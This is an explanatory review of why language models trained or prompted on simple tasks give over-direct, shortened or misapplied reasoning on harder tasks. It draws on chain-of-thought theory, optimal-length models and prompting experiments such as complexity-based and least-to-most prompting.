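# Simplified thinking in language models: why simple training tasks and examples lead to over-direct answers on hard tasks

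## What simplified thinking is and how to recognise it

A large language model can answer a question immediately or write out intermediate steps first. Simplified thinking is the tendency to answer harder tasks in the short, direct way that suited simpler tasks the model saw in training or in the prompt (the text a user supplies).

Suppose a developer trains a model on one-step sums. A typical question is "A bakery has 12 rolls and bakes 8 more. How many rolls does it have?", and the training text gives only the answer, 20. A user then asks, "A bakery fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each. It sells 40 rolls in the morning and half of the remainder in the afternoon, packs what is left into bags of 4, and sells each bag for 3 dollars. How much money do the bags bring in?" The solution takes five steps, and a model can go wrong in three ways.

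| Response | What the model writes | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended chain of thought | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 40 = 56; 56 ÷ 2 = 28; 28 ÷ 4 = 7; 7 × 3 = 21 | 21 |
| Skipped reasoning | no steps | 36 |
| Shortened reasoning | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 40 = 56; 56 ÷ 4 = 14; 14 × 3 = 42 | 42 |
| Misapplied reasoning | 12 + 8 + 40 + 4 + 3 = 67 | 67 |

The shortened response leaves out the afternoon sales. The misapplied one adds up every figure in the question, a rule that worked for all the training sums but fails here. The forms can overlap. If the model had written only 67, a reader would see that it had skipped the reasoning, but could suspect it had used the old rule only by working out which figures add up to 67.

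*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example. The test question asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the prompt included a similar problem about tennis balls with only its final answer, the model answered 27. When the prompt also showed the working for the tennis-ball problem, the model wrote out two steps and reached the correct answer, 9. The tennis-ball problem also takes two steps, so it was no easier than the test question, and the prompts differed only in how it was answered. "Simple" training or prompting can therefore mean easy problems, bare answers, or both, as in the bakery example, and an experiment has to separate them.

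### Terms

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces them one at a time. It can write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer, or it can give the answer directly. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the answer is 1854. A direct answer may consist of two tokens, "185" and "4", while a chain of thought reaches the same answer through the longer sequence "185", "6", "minus", "2", "equals", "185", "4". Each additional token gives the model another round of computation before it gives its final answer.

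Examples in a prompt can change how a model answers without changing the model itself. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this in-context learning and distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which contain no solved examples, from one-shot and few-shot prompts, which contain one or several.

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Special markers separate this reasoning trace from the answer, so a program can check whether a trace is present. Many of these models are hybrids, which let a user switch the reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes in the same model.

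The experiments repeatedly use two kinds of training, which *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes as stages in making reasoning models. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce given responses token by token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model samples its own solutions and is rewarded when an automatic check finds the answer correct. Fine-tuning teaches the form of a response as well as its content, so answer-only data, which pair questions with answers without reasoning traces, also teach the model to go straight to the answer. A reward for correct answers alone doesn't specify how long the reasoning should be.

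The source task is the task the model trained on or saw examples of, in this case the one-step sums. The target task is the different, usually harder task that the model does next.

### What counts as harder

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, study easy-to-hard generalization, which is how well a model does on hard problems after training only on easy ones. They use seven measures of difficulty. Six reflect human notions of difficulty, such as school grade, experts' ratings, question length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is based on how poorly models predict the right answer after training on varying amounts of data. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, they count problems with two or three reasoning steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard.

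These measures agree less than one might expect. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimates the difficulty of questions from the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six test sets, using a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)). A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. The method picks the abilities and difficulties that best fit the models' successes and failures.

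The resulting difficulty scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. School grade and question length did no better on most sets. Models don't reliably fail more often on questions with more steps, even though the number of steps is the natural measure of difficulty for simplified thinking, where the fault is leaving steps out. A study that sorts its problems by school grade may not have separated easy from hard for a model at all.

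### A behaviour without an agreed name

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) calls research on such failures fragmented, and papers use even the most common term, "shortcut", differently. In the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), it means a surface-level heuristic or a direct association that replaces the intermediate steps, which is close to skipped and misapplied reasoning. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) applies it to training examples that a model can fit through superficial patterns such as template matching. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), shortcut reasoning means taking the answer from a hint or loophole while still writing a plausible trace, which need not be short.

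"Underthinking" has at least two meanings. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses it for too little thinking on hard problems, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly uses it for abnormally short or skipped reasoning. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses it for a model dropping promising approaches too early and jumping to others. In that paper's data, wrong answers used on average 225% more tokens than right ones, so a search for short responses would miss this kind of underthinking.

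"Lazy reasoning" also has no settled meaning. *Light-IF* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to traces that restate a user's instructions without checking them, while *D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to long, repetitive traces that never break the task into parts. "Reasoning-trace collapse" has a narrower and clearer meaning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) uses it for cases where a reasoning model progressively stops producing complete, non-empty traces during fine-tuning. This is one form of skipped reasoning, and its cause is known. Evidence described with any of these terms is relevant to simplified thinking only when the response is too short for its task or follows a rule from an easier task.

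### Lost ability or lost habit

A model that answers the bakery question with only "36" may have lost the ability to work through five steps, or it may still be able to but no longer do so unless prompted. These two faults need different fixes, and the answer alone does not show which one the model has.

The basic test scores the same model twice, and *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) calls the two scores free and forced accuracy. For free accuracy, the model completes the prompt as it does by default. For forced accuracy, the tester begins the response with the marker that opens the reasoning block, so that the model starts by reasoning. With an ordinary language model, the tester instead asks it to work step by step. If free accuracy has fallen since the training on the source task but forced accuracy has held, the model can still reason but has lost the habit of doing so.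 If both have fallen, lost ability is a serious possibility.

Sheikh's own experiment shows that it is only a candidate. He trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter model to reason, using the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions, repeated about eight times each, and the other on 4,480 solutions, used once each. Both then solved about 95% of held-out competition problems. He next trained both copies on everyday instructions for twenty updates at a high learning rate, after which neither opened its reasoning block unprompted. Their free accuracy now differed by 9.7 points, but their forced accuracy, measured by making them start reasoning, differed by 35.4 points. The forced accuracy of the copy trained on repeated solutions had dropped to 59.3%, and it often stopped reasoning after a few lines or repeated itself.

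That looks like lost ability, and two attempts to make the model keep reasoning seemed to confirm it. Adding the word "Wait" whenever it stopped too soon recovered 41% of the extra loss, and preventing it from ending its turn before closing the reasoning block recovered 43%. Sheikh then trained the model for five updates on correct solutions to new problems, which closed 98% of the gap. Twenty updates on traces that contained almost no mathematics did just as well, so the training cannot have worked by reteaching the mathematics. Low forced accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether the ability is lost until someone has tried a little retraining, although high forced accuracy is good evidence that it survives. The retraining result comes from a single model tested on mathematics.

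Twist and colleagues use a variant without forcing, in which they compute accuracy only over the responses that contain a valid trace. If this accuracy stays high while valid traces become rare, the model is reasoning less often but no worse. This method is open to selection bias, because the questions on which a model still reasons may differ from those on which it has stopped. Forcing avoids this bias by treating every question the same way.

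The opposite condition, in which the model must answer without reasoning, is hard to enforce. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models told to give only an answer still write out some reasoning, most of all on open-ended questions. Suppressing the reasoning also reduces accuracy most on those questions; on yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed near 85% across several forms of the instruction. A comparison of "direct" and "reasoned" answers can therefore understate the value of reasoning steps unless the experimenters check what the model wrote. Sprague and colleagues checked by recording how early in each response the answer appeared.

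None of these scores shows where a fault came from. Attributing it to the source task also requires a control, either the same model before the training or the same question without the simple examples in the prompt.

### Where a direct answer is the right one

A direct answer is a fault only when intermediate steps would have helped. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that showing worked examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models on GSM8K, but on problems that need a single operation the gain was very small or negative.

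Sprague and colleagues gave the best-known account of this limit, which is that a chain of thought helps mainly on symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct-answer prompts, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. They found the same pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, an exam that covers many subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions that had an equals sign in the question or the response.

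These figures date from when models had to be prompted to reason step by step, and later reasoning models have changed which tasks benefit from thinking. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested comprehension of sentences with clauses nested inside one another. On the hardest questions about deeply nested sentences, thinking raised a Claude model's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8%. This is a grammar task, although keeping track of who chased whom is arguably a symbolic operation.

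*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, October 2025) studied overthinking, the opposite fault, in which a model reasons far more than a task needs. On simple queries, the 14 models tested took five to twenty times as long when they used thinking, with little or no gain in accuracy. The benefit grew with difficulty. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking raised accuracy from 97.4% to 100% on first-grade word problems, from 76.0% to 90.4% on fifth-grade problems, and from 74.8% to 91.5% on GSM8K. On date arithmetic at the hardest of five levels, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 45.4%. Because skipping the thinking lowers accuracy much more on hard problems than on easy ones, a habit of answering directly that suits the source task can do harm on the target.

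Aggarwal and colleagues found an even sharper contrast. Turning thinking on raised Qwen3-8B's score from 95.9% to 98.1% on easy questions and from 14.0% to 47.7% on hard ones. The gain on hard questions is large partly because they kept only reasoning tasks on which a small thinking model beat a much larger non-thinking one by more than ten points.

Thinking can also lower accuracy. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters in a text, and Qwen3.6-27B, given four examples, scored 95.2% without thinking and 88.6% with it. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that thinking models gain little, or fall behind, on tasks that mainly reward recognising a pattern, so a model is right to answer such questions briefly.

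Studies disagree on whether thinking helps models recall facts. Zhang and colleagues found negligible benefit, whatever the difficulty of the task. But only one of their three recall tasks, a set of short factual questions, tested what a model remembers. One of the others asked models to find a fact in a long text, and the other asked them to notice that a question had no answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) concentrated on short factual questions in *Thinking to Recall*. They found that switching reasoning on in three hybrid models raised the chance of a correct answer, and often raised it most when the model had many attempts, up to 100 per question. Zhang and colleagues scored a single answer per question, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) also reports gains from switching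 thinking on for most of the models tested, including GPT-5 on short factual questions.

Most of the recall questions have no steps to work through, so the gains on them must come from something else. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the trace of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and single-answer accuracy on one question set still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The rest of the benefit came largely from related facts the model wrote down before answering. The appearance of a question is therefore a poor guide to whether answering it directly is a fault. It is safer to compare the same model's answers with and without reasoning on that task.

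Reasoning models may even underuse their reasoning traces on such questions. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added an instruction to think step by step, which these models do not need for mathematics. For GPT-OSS-20B, recall improved by 1.1% and 1.3% on two sets of factual questions, while accuracy on MATH fell in three models. The effect on recall is small, but it suggests that training on mathematics and code has not fully taught these models to reason when recalling facts.

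## Theory: why hard tasks need steps and why simple examples do not teach them

Written steps help most on symbolic tasks, where each operation needs the result of the one before. Much of the reason is the design of the transformer, the neural network behind almost all large language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, and the output of the last layer determines the next token. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, so a longer question gets more parallel computation, but the number of operations that can run in sequence stays the same however hard the question is. Writing out steps gets around this limit because each written token goes back into the first layer, and the model runs through all its layers again with the intermediate results to build on.

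### What a single pass can compute

Suppose someone hides a ball under cup A in a row of five cups, A to E, and then swaps the cups in pairs ten times: A with C, B with D, C with E, A with E, A with B, C with D, B with E, D with E, A with C, and B with D. A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap produces C, C, E, A, B, B, E, D, D, B. For each letter it needs only the previous letter and the next swap. A model that answers directly has to work out the final B from all ten swaps within its stack of layers.

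A model could use fewer layers than there are swaps by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at the same time, and then combining the results in pairs. This reduces ten swaps to five, three, two and then one in four rounds, and a thousand swaps would take ten rounds. A deep enough model could therefore answer the ten-swap question directly. But the number of rounds keeps growing with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed.

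In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) let the number of written steps grow with the input length n and determine which yes-or-no problems some transformer could solve at every input length.

| Steps written | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with a very small (logarithmic) memory |
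| About n | Every problem that a finite automaton can solve, and some others |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a device with a fixed number of states that updates its state each time it reads a symbol. In the cups example, the states are the ball's five possible positions. The proof for a chain of about n steps works much like the written solution above. At each step the transformer looks up the next input symbol, combines it with the state it wrote last, and writes the new state. An input of n symbols takes n + 1 steps, and the last step gives the answer.

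These results assume that the transformer's numbers have only about log n bits of precision. The claim that a transformer without written steps cannot follow every automaton also depends on the standard but unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens) and a slightly modified way of normalising each layer's input. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers that answer without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

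*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related result using circuits. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) summarises this line of work: a constant-depth transformer appears limited in what it can represent exactly, but with a chain of thought of polynomial length it can simulate any function that a polynomial-size circuit describes. Intuitively, the transformer can write down the output of each gate in turn.

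The result for about log n steps is the most relevant to shortened reasoning. A chain of that length grows very slowly, from about 10 steps for an input of a thousand symbols to about 20 for a million, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any reasoning problem on which it would help. On a strictly serial task, a model whose chains barely lengthen as problems get larger may do little better than one that writes no steps.

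These results concern what some transformer with ideal weights could do on every input of every length. A real model may still answer most ten-swap questions directly. Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their positive results don't show that transformers can learn to use the steps.

### The best length for a chain

A longer chain also has a cost, because every step is another chance to make a mistake. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, put both effects into one formula. A task consists of T operations, such as additions, and the model divides them evenly among N steps. In each step it first writes a sub-question and then answers it. In the simplest version of the model, the sub-question is wrong with probability T/C, where C is the largest task size that training has prepared the model for. The answer is wrong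 with probability T/(NM), where M is the model's ability, measured by how many operations it can handle in one step. The final answer is right only if every step is right, so the accuracy is

A(N) = α · [(1 − T/C) · (1 − T/(NM))]^N

The factor α depends on the task but not on the number of steps, so it does not affect comparisons of chain lengths for the same task.

The table gives accuracy divided by α for a model with M = 10 and C = 100, on an easy task with two operations and a hard task with nine.

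| Steps written | Easy task (T = 2) | Hard task (T = 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.784 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.251 |
| 3 | | 0.258 |
| 4 | | 0.247 |
| 9 | | 0.166 |

The best number of steps is one for the easy task and three for the hard one. If the model carries its one-step approach over to the hard task, it reaches only 35% of the best accuracy it could achieve there. If it instead uses too many steps, one for each of the nine operations, it still reaches 64%.

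The hard task shows why there is a best length. The expected number of wrong sub-answers is N × T/(NM) = 0.9 for any number of steps, but the chance that there are none rises from 0.1 with one step towards a ceiling of about 0.41. Most of that gain comes from the first few splits, while every additional step multiplies the accuracy by the same 0.91, the chance of writing the right sub-question.

If N need not be a whole number, the best length is

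N* = (T/M) · a/(a − 1)

where a is the number greater than 1 that satisfies a − ln a = 1 − ln(1 − T/C). (Wu and colleagues write the same solution with the Lambert W function.) For the two tasks, N* is 1.13 and 2.70. The hard task has 4.5 times as many operations but needs only about 2.4 times as many steps, because the best number of operations per step also rises, from 1.8 to 3.3.

The best length, N*, is inversely proportional to the model's ability, M. If M doubles to 20, N* for the hard task halves to 1.35, and one step does slightly better than two (0.501 against 0.497). The short answer that was a serious fault in the weaker model is then the right choice. Whether a short response to a hard question shows simplified thinking therefore depends on how much the model can do in a single step.

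Wu and colleagues tested these predictions on small GPT-2 models with five to nine layers, which they trained to add up numbers in steps of different sizes. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. As the formula predicts, the best chain length was longer for harder problems and shorter for deeper models. A six-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length beat a nine-layer model trained on a mixture of lengths.

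Wu and colleagues found similar patterns in larger models. On the hardest level of MATH, the best number of steps fell from 14 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 for one with 72 billion. The correlation between question difficulty and the best number of steps was 0.57 for the smaller model and between 0.30 and 0.47 for the others tested on MATH. To obtain solutions of different lengths, the researchers put worked examples of three levels of complexity in the prompt, so their method relied on models adjusting their reasoning to the examples.

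Wu and colleagues note in the 2026 version of their paper that developers often reuse the same chains of thought for supervised training across different models and tasks. If the best length depends on both the model and the task, a single set of chains will be too short for some combinations and too long for others.

The formula makes two questionable assumptions. First, it assumes that error rates are linear, which they need not be. Wu and colleagues also treat more general error rates, but there they prove only that a lower bound on the best length changes with difficulty and ability as expected, not that the best length itself does. Second, it assumes that a single mistake ruins the answer, but reasoning models often check and correct their work, so long chains should hurt accuracy less than the formula implies.

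*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* partly supports this suspicion. In models trained by reinforcement learning, accuracy again peaked at an intermediate length in mathematics and in code. But the accuracy of the model's most common answer kept improving with length, even where the accuracy of individual answers levelled off or fell. The decline past the peak therefore seems to come more from answers varying between attempts than from the model becoming less able to find the right one.

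Accuracy may also fall more abruptly than the formula suggests when the chain is too short. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that each question has a sharp threshold, a number of tokens that the chain of thought must exceed for the model to solve it. A smooth curve for a whole test set would then be an average over many such thresholds. A model that keeps to the chain length of its source task would lose no accuracy on questions whose threshold is below that length and would fail almost all the others.

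### What one-step examples leave undecided

One possible reason a model would choose a chain that is too short is that simple examples don't show how to handle harder problems. Suppose every example in a prompt or a training set involves one swap, such as "The ball is under A. Swap A with C. Answer: C." The rule "apply the first swap and stop" fits all of them, and so does "apply every swap in order." On the ten-swap question, the first rule gives C and the second gives B.

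Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help. In Bayesian terms, a learner's relative confidence in two rules after seeing some examples is

(prior odds) × (how probable the examples are under one rule ÷ how probable they are under the other)

Both rules give every one-swap example the same probability, so the second factor is always 1. After a thousand such examples, the odds are the same as at the start, and the learner's choice still depends on its initial preference. A single two-swap example on which the rules disagree would be enough to decide between them.

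*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) studied what transformers prefer in such cases, using families of tasks in which the complex family contains the simple one. The probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol in an order-1 Markov chain, and on the last three symbols in an order-3 chain. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols make no difference, so a sequence from an order-1 chain fits both descriptions.

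They trained a GPT-2-style transformer on an equal mix of sequences from both families, with new random probabilities for every sequence. They then compared its predictions on unseen sequences with those obtained by counting pairs of symbols (which suits order 1) or runs of four (which suits order 3). Its predictions matched those from pair counts on order-1 sequences and those from counts of runs of four on order-3 sequences. The model had learned to use the simplest family sufficient for the data. Deora and colleagues found the same behaviour in linear regression and in sequences generated by artificial grammars.

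They explain this preference as a Bayesian version of Occam's razor, which weighs how well a family fits the data against how complex it is. With an alphabet of three symbols, an order-1 chain has three sets of next-symbol probabilities and an order-3 chain has 27. The larger family can produce many more kinds of sequence, so it spreads its probability more thinly and gives less to any sequence that a simple chain would produce. The simple family is therefore preferred for such sequences, even though the complex one can fit them just as well.

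Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on strings of bits. The examples in the prompt fitted two rules, copying the first bit or taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth, and GPT-4 consistently followed the copying rule. The Bayesian account could explain this. Suppose there are five bits, and a learner thinks it equally likely that the rule copies one bit or takes the majority of three. Each of the five copying rules then starts with a probability of 1/10, and each of the ten majority rules starts with 1/20. If the examples rule out all but one rule of each kind, the remaining copying rule is twice as likely as the remaining majority rule.

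A model shown one-step examples won't necessarily prefer "apply the rule once", because it isn't clear which rule is simpler. In words, "apply every swap" is no more complicated than "apply the first swap and stop". But a model that answers in a single pass needs far less computation for one swap than for ten, so the one-step rule may be simpler in the sense that matters here. Deora and colleagues did not test this. In their Markov-chain test, the symbol to be predicted always came from the same process as the context. By contrast, when a model is shown simple examples and then asked a visibly harder question, the question itself is a sign that the simple rule may no longer be enough.

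In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) study what a model learns from examples with and without worked steps. In their theory, every text a model trains on comes from some hidden task, and a prompt gives the model evidence about which task the user has in mind. Examples that show only answers reduce the ambiguity about the task, and under the right conditions this ambiguity shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Earlier theory implied that examples always help in this way, which contradicts experience. Jiao and colleagues say the earlier theory went wrong by ignoring that some tasks are much more likely than others to begin with, and they derive a threshold for when examples help.

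In this theory, examples with worked steps also lead the model to break the problem into sub-tasks it already mastered in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. An example that gives only the answer can show the model what the user wants but not how to work it out. Jiao and colleagues criticise explanations of chain of thought that rely only on computational depth, because they leave out the model's uncertainty about what it is supposed to do. The two accounts are compatible, because a model may need written steps to solve the ten-swap problem and also need an example, or some other cue, to start writing them.

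### When long solutions are rare in training

A model can also learn to answer briefly because most of its training solutions are brief, even if it has seen enough long ones to learn the method. Tsilivis and colleagues analysed this case with the parity problem, where the input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A fraction p of the training demonstrations are long, meaning they give the running products x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, up to the full product. The rest are short and give only the answer.

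Even a shallow transformer could in principle answer directly by counting the minus signs, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. But this is hard to learn from short demonstrations. A rule that leaves out even one of the numbers does no better than guessing, so training can't improve the rule gradually. Researchers believe that neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn parity this way. The long demonstrations are easy to learn from, because each step only multiplies the previous product by the next number.

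Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers on a mixture of both kinds, using standard next-token prediction. With 50 numbers and p = 0.75, the models quickly learned to write long, correct solutions. After almost 13 million sequences with p = 0.25, they still gave short answers and were right only half the time. The threshold between the two outcomes was about p = 1/3.

That threshold follows from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. A well-trained model has learned that a solution is long with probability p, but it can only guess the answer when the solution is short.

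- The first token is x₁ in every long solution and, by chance, in half of the short ones. Its total probability is p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2, which is more than half, so the model writes x₁.
- After x₁, the solution continues with probability 2p/(1 + p) and ends with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p). Ending is more probable whenever 1 − p is greater than 2p, that is, when p is below 1/3.

Below the threshold, the model therefore writes x₁ and stops, even though it has learned the long method. Sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities instead shows this, because the model then writes a long, correct solution with probability p and guesses otherwise. With p = 0.25, it is right 62.5% of the time.

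Reinforcement learning can bring the ability out. In the simplest method that Tsilivis and colleagues analysed, called STaR, the model samples solutions, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. Nearly all the long solutions are right and half of the short ones are wrong, so each round removes half of the short solutions and keeps the long ones. The odds of a long solution double every time:

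p/(1 − p) → 2p/(1 − p)

Starting from p = 0.25, the share rises to 0.40 after one round and passes the threshold. Starting from p = 0.05, passing it takes four rounds, with shares of 0.10, 0.17, 0.30 and 0.46. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear model, provided that long demonstrations are not exponentially rare. In experiments with transformers, several reinforcement learning methods raised accuracy from chance to 100% within a few updates. But when reinforcement learning began too early in training, the solutions sometimes grew longer without becoming correct.

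The same pattern appeared in less artificial tasks. A GPT-2 model trained to multiply five-digit numbers rose from about 0% to 100% accuracy when training switched to reinforcement learning. Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, with worked solutions for only 5% of the problems. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on worked solutions for all of them, and reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap. This result is harder to interpret than the parity result, because pretraining had already included step-by-step solutions and the model seems to have drawn on them later in the process.

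If a model never samples a long solution, the reward cannot reinforce one. Answer-only data could therefore do more lasting harm than data with a low share of worked solutions, at least in a model with no other source of long solutions.

A reward for correct answers does not always favour longer chains either. In the analysis by Wu and colleagues, a chain length becomes more common when its accuracy is above the model's current average, so the most accurate length eventually dominates. That is the long chain on parity, but a single step on the easy task in the table above, where the accuracies are close (0.784 against 0.778). A model trained only on the easy task would slowly drift towards one-step answers, and would do badly on the hard task if it kept the habit. A model trained on both tasks that could tell them apart would learn to use one step for the easy task and three for the hard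 one.

### The missing link between source and target

These theories show that short chains can reduce accuracy and that ordinary training can bias a model toward them. They leave open whether a model would carry this habit from an easy source task to a harder target, and they don't predict how often today's models will do so. Wu and colleagues work out the best length separately for each task size. Deora and colleagues draw the examples and the prediction from the same process. Tsilivis and colleagues train and test on the same problem, and leave different target tasks to future work.

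The answer also depends on what a model has already learned. Many of the results come from small transformers trained from scratch on a single problem, so their behavior reflects only that training. A commercial model is trained on many worked solutions before it sees the simple examples, and nobody can calculate from theory how much those solutions will influence its response to a hard question compared with the examples.

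## Prompting experiments: what simple or direct examples do to the answer

The influence of simple examples is easiest to measure in a prompt, because prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A drop in accuracy therefore can't mean that the model has lost an ability. If a model does worse after simple examples than after complex ones, the simple examples may have hurt its accuracy or may only have helped less. Telling these apart requires also testing the model without examples.

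### Examples with few steps and with many

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, tested whether worked examples with more steps make better prompts. They placed eight examples before each GSM8K question, using either the longest solutions in the training set, averaging 9.0 steps, or randomly chosen ones, averaging 2.8. The longer examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 49.7% to 55.4% and that of Codex, a related OpenAI model, from 60.4% to 66.6%, but two much smaller models barely improved. The longer examples also led Codex to write more steps of its own.

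Eight examples with nine-step solutions contain more steps in total than eight with three-step solutions, and they also make the prompt longer. Fu and colleagues tested both differences as alternative explanations on 200 GSM8K questions.

| Prompt | Examples | Steps in total | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine steps per example | 8 | 72 | 58.5% |
| Three steps per example | 24 | 72 | 51.0% |
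| Nine steps per example, each half as long | 8 | 72 | 51.0% |
| Examples with the most text | 8 | 59 | 57.0% |

On GSM8K, eight long examples beat 24 short ones with the same total number of steps by 7.5 points, or 15 questions. Halving the length of each step lowered the score by the same amount, so the number of steps is not all that matters. The prompt with the most text came within three questions of the best one. These controls rule out the total number of steps as the explanation, but they hardly separate the effect of steps per example from that of the amount of text. The results on MathQA, another set of word problems, separate them better, since the prompt with the most text scored 31.0% and the one with the most steps per example scored 42.5%.

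Problems with long solutions are usually harder, so in these comparisons either the length of the example solutions or the difficulty of the problems could affect the model's answer. In another test, Fu and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping the prompt the same. They sampled 50 solutions to each question and took the most common answer. Counting only the longer solutions, typically the longest 30 or 40, gave better results than counting all 50, while counting only the shortest gave worse ones.

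If short examples cause simplified thinking, they should do the most harm on hard questions. Fu and colleagues contradict themselves on this point. In their discussion, they write that long examples help on questions that need few steps and make little difference on hard ones. But in the caption of the chart they are discussing, they report the reverse for GSM8K, where short examples do better on questions of up to three steps and long examples do better on the rest.

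*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) compares two prompts for Codex on GSM8K. Both used the same two-step problem as their only example. One gave an ordinary worked solution, and the other first listed the sub-questions to answer. Listing the sub-questions lowered accuracy on two-step questions from 76.7% to 74.5% but raised it from 39.1% to 45.2% on questions with five or more steps. Since the example was equally easy in both prompts, the improvement on the hard questions came from showing Codex how to break a problem down.

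### Problems that outgrow the examples

Zhou and colleagues also tested problems longer than the examples. The task was to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". The prompt contained one list of two words and one of three, and the test lists had 4 to 12 words.

| Examples in the prompt | 4 words | 6 words | 8 words | 10 words | 12 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
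| Answers only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary worked solutions | 84.2% | 69.2% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 31.8% |
| Least-to-most solutions | 94.0% | 88.4% | 83.0% | 76.4% | 74.0% |

In least-to-most prompting, the model first splits a problem into smaller ones and then solves them in order, with the earlier answers in the prompt. The ordinary and least-to-most worked solutions used the same two lists. The ordinary solution for three words started from scratch, whereas the least-to-most solution took the answer for the first two words and added a letter, a step that works for a list of any length. In the Bayesian account of examples, the ordinary solutions leave more uncertainty about the rule for longer lists. Using eight ordinary examples instead of two raised accuracy on 12-word lists only to 38.4%.

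Accuracy would fall with length even if the risk of a mistake per word stayed the same. A method that gets 84.2% of four-word lists right would then get 0.842³, or 59.7%, of twelve-word lists right. With ordinary examples, the model got only 31.8% right. For least-to-most prompting, the same calculation gives 83.1%, and the actual result was 74.0%. The risk per word therefore rises when the lists are longer than those in the examples, and it rises more with ordinary examples. The model may have picked up a method that suits only short lists, but joining twelve letters may also be harder per letter than joining four.

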